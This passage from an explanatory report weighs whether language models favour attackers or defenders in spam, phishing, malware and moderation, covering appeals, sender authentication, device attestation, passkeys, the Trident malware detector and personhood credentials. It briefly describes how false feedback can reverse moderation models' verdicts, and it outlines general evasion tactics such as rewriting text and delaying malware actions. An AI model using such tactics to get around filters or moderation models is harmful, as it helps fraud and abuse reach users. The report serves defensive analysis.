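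The conflict is limited, because Article 17's list of required disclosures includes the rule that a post broke but not the filter's score, its threshold or the words that raised the score. Attackers learn a good deal from the verdict alone, as the Android experiment showed, and any user can see that a post has disappeared. Secrecy about reasons may therefore hurt honest users more than attackers. Limiting the number of accounts one person can use does more to stop attackers from testing the filter, and honest users rarely need dozens of accounts.

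Appeals also help the filter, because each successful one identifies a false positive that the operator can add to the training data. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made promises by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, legally binding. Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from 11 to 20.

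Making reporting easier also makes it easier to abuse. The EU Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of abusive notices being used to silence other people's speech. A language model can write thousands of plausible complaints, and in experiments false feedback has caused moderation models to reverse many of their verdicts. The Act gives priority to reports from organisations with a record of accuracy, and they can lose that status if they misuse it. Because priority depends on who sent the report, an attacker gains little from better wording.

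### Senders, accounts and payments

The same principle applies to email. Sender authentication links every message to a domain. A criminal can still register a domain, but once the provider blocks it, the criminal has to buy another or hijack someone's mailbox. Some legitimate mail also fails authentication, for example when a forwarding service relays it through a server that the sender's domain has not approved.

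An account's age and history are harder to fake quickly. A model can write five years' worth of plausible messages in an afternoon, but it cannot make a provider's records show that they arrived over five years. Attackers must wait or take over an old account. Account theft weakens this safeguard, and phishing services such as EvilTokens hijack thousands of mailboxes. Relying heavily on history also penalises honest newcomers, such as a new business or someone who changed their email address after being harassed.

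Payment trails help because most fraud depends on money reaching someone. A scammer can send each victim a different story, but if all the victims pay into the same bank account, the bank can connect the cases. Criminals respond by recruiting people to receive and forward the money, who take a share of it. Payment checks also reduce honest users' privacy and may shut out people without bank accounts.

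European law already requires some of these checks. Under the Council's text, online marketplaces must collect traders' details and make their best efforts to verify them, for instance against official registers, copies of identity documents or certified statements from a payment account. The text also rules out excessive or costly investigations, so a careful forger may still get through. The duty covers traders, and most people who post on social media face no such check.

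Identity checks can make the remaining group worse by driving away legitimate people. This happened in Pew's survey, where many careful people refused to give their details. A social network that demanded identity documents might also lose whistleblowers and political dissidents but keep fraudsters with stolen passports.

### Devices and logins

Device attestation lets a website check that a request comes from a genuine phone or computer. The device uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about its hardware and software, and the website verifies the signature. This blocks attackers who simulate thousands of phones on one server, because simulated phones lack valid keys.

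Attackers can buy real phones instead. If a phone costs $50 and supports 20 accounts before the service blocks it, attestation adds $2.50 to the price of each account. That would make bulk spam unprofitable, but it would matter little to a fraudster who expects thousands of dollars from one victim. Attestation also doesn't verify who is using the device, and an AI agent can operate a genuine phone. Attestation can exclude people with old devices or alternative operating systems, and it lets a few manufacturers decide which devices count as genuine.

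Phishing-resistant login protects people even when a filter fails. With a passkey, the user's device holds a separate secret key for each website and checks the site's address before using it. A fake sign-in page has the wrong address, so the device has no key for it, however convincing the email was. A one-time code gives weaker protection because an attacker can persuade the victim to type it into the fake page.

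Device-code phishing gets around this protection because the victim signs in on Microsoft's real page, where the passkey works normally. An organisation can prevent this by switching off device-code sign-in for employees who don't need it. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant login in its account of the disguised attachment, but gives no figure for how many attacks it prevents. Honest users can be locked out if they lose the key, and if the service lets them back in through an ordinary email link, attackers can try that route too.

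### Behavioural analysis

Saul and colleagues provide the best measurement of how long behavioural evidence lasts. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 4,307 malicious programs had done on test machines, and it wrote 13,998 rules for recognising similar behaviour. The researchers discarded every rule that didn't work or matched any of 7,006 harmless programs, which left 8,648.

A program that matched none of the rules counted as harmless, and one that matched more than six groups of similar rules counted as malicious. Gemini classified the programs in between. The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote of the rules, Gemini's own classification of each report and a static classifier. The table gives averages over the year of testing.

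| Detector | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static classifier, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behavioural rules, with Gemini for doubtful cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident's F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year, without retraining, while the static classifier's fell to 0.91. Gemini alone would have been a poor filter because, in a test on 1,000 reports, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, though it caught 96.2% of the malware. Checking its rules against known harmless software removed most of these false positives.

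The results may still be too favourable. The malware was at least five years old when Gemini analysed it, so the model may have learned about later versions from articles published since. Also, nobody tried to write malware that avoided the rules. An attacker could delay the harmful actions until the program has left the test machine, or carry them out slowly enough to resemble normal use, although encrypting files slowly would give a ransomware victim more time to notice.

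Behavioural analysis of people raises more objections than behavioural analysis of programs. A service that records typing rhythm, contacts and working hours gathers sensitive information about all its users to catch a few abusers. It may also misjudge people who use a screen reader or type with one hand.

### Proof of personhood

Several groups have proposed personhood credentials, which would show that an account belongs to a real person without showing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who has not already received a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one. In the more careful designs, cryptography gives the holder a different pseudonym on each website, so two websites cannot match their records of the same person. The pseudonym on any one website stays the same, so that website can limit each person to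 one account and make a ban last.

Requiring a different person's credential for each account would make fake accounts more expensive than any other safeguard here would. A model can write 10,000 different profiles, but the attacker would also need credentials from 10,000 people. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, a campaign with 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000. However, credentials for the 52 false responses needed in Westwood's most demanding election poll would cost only $1,040.

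Critics doubt that people will keep their credentials to themselves. Survey workers already trade account numbers, and someone who needs money may see little harm in lending a credential to a stranger. Supporters can reply that a rented credential loses its value once a website bans it, and its owner loses access too. The threat of a ban deters people only if they care about that website, and a ban is a harsh penalty for someone whose credential a thief has used.

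An authority that decides who counts as a person online could also refuse refugees or political opponents, or make a mistake that is hard to correct. World, the best-known private project, scans people's irises to prevent them from registering twice. This avoids dependence on government documents, but people must trust a company with a bodily feature they cannot change. Having several issuers would reduce the power of each, but one person could then collect a credential from every issuer. Issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but that weakens the privacy the design is meant to provide.

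Even a perfect credential system would only establish that a real person holds an account. That person could still paste in a chatbot's answers or send spam. Credentials are therefore most useful where the harm comes from large numbers of accounts, as with fake reviews, and least useful where a single message can do the harm.

### Controls at the model's developer

The company that runs a model can act before any abusive text reaches a filter. It can train the model to refuse, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and warn other companies about the misuse it has seen.

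Refusals can make a model less useful for evading filters. In EvoHarmBench, GPT-5.5 was a far worse rewriter than a DeepSeek model, largely because it refused or removed the harmful content. But anyone can download the DeepSeek model and use it instead. Refusals also fail when a request looks innocent. Making an email more polite or a script easier to read is ordinary office work, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to the honest majority of users.

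Closing accounts costs attackers more, because they lose whatever they spent on getting them. It also gives the developer evidence. For example, a developer that finds an account used to write phishing emails may learn the address of the fake sign-in page before anyone receives a message. Sharing that address is more useful than sharing the text, because the next email will be worded differently but may lead to the same page. But to find these accounts, the developer has to examine its customers' conversations, many of which are private.

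Developers' controls don't work on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. These controls will therefore last longest for tasks that only the best models can do, such as finding new software flaws, but they already do little to stop someone from rewriting a few sentences.

### Who gains more

The first argument that language models will favour defenders is that defenders have more information. A large mail provider sees billions of messages, knows which senders are new, and hears from users when it makes a mistake, while a spammer sees little beyond their own results. The provider can also use the same models as the attacker to write rules, label examples and produce disguised variants for training. Microsoft adds that AI changes the appearance of an attack more than its infrastructure or behaviour. Trident,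 a filter that a language model made more durable, also supports this view.

Those who expect attackers to gain more start from timing. The filter has to be in place before the attack, so the attacker can study it first. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until none objects. A defender also has to judge every item correctly, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a chance *q* of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

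1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*q*), an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. If the provider recognises that the attempts are related and blocks the source after 50, the chance falls to 5%. The argument that an attacker needs only a few successes is therefore strongest when a defender judges each item separately. Grouping attempts by shared accounts, links or payments removes much of the attacker's advantage, and rewriting the text leaves those connections in place.

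The two sides also face different costs when they use the same models, because the attacker pays to write the abusive messages but the defender has to check the legitimate ones too. At GPT-5 nano's list price, reading just the 10 million spam emails that Gmail blocks each minute would cost a little over $200 million a year. A provider can avoid most of that cost by sending only doubtful messages to the model, and Google can run its own models for less. A small company has fewer options, and the free version of Rspamd caught far less spam than most commercial products in the June 2026 test. If defenders gain from language models, the largest will probably gain most, and attackers can move to services with weaker filters.

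More data doesn't help if nobody has labelled it, and a defender's records contain the least information about abuse that went unnoticed. Phishing victims often complain, which gives mail providers labels, though late, but a reader persuaded by polite propaganda has no reason to report it.

Both sides are therefore right about different kinds of abuse. Defenders have the advantage against bulk email fraud and most malware, where the attacker needs accounts, servers and some harmful action that a filter can observe. Attackers have the advantage with hateful posts, reviews and survey answers, where the text itself does the damage and an operator has fewer other signals to use. Targeted phishing is in between, because one email may be enough, but phishing-resistant login and payment checks can still stop the theft after the email arrives.
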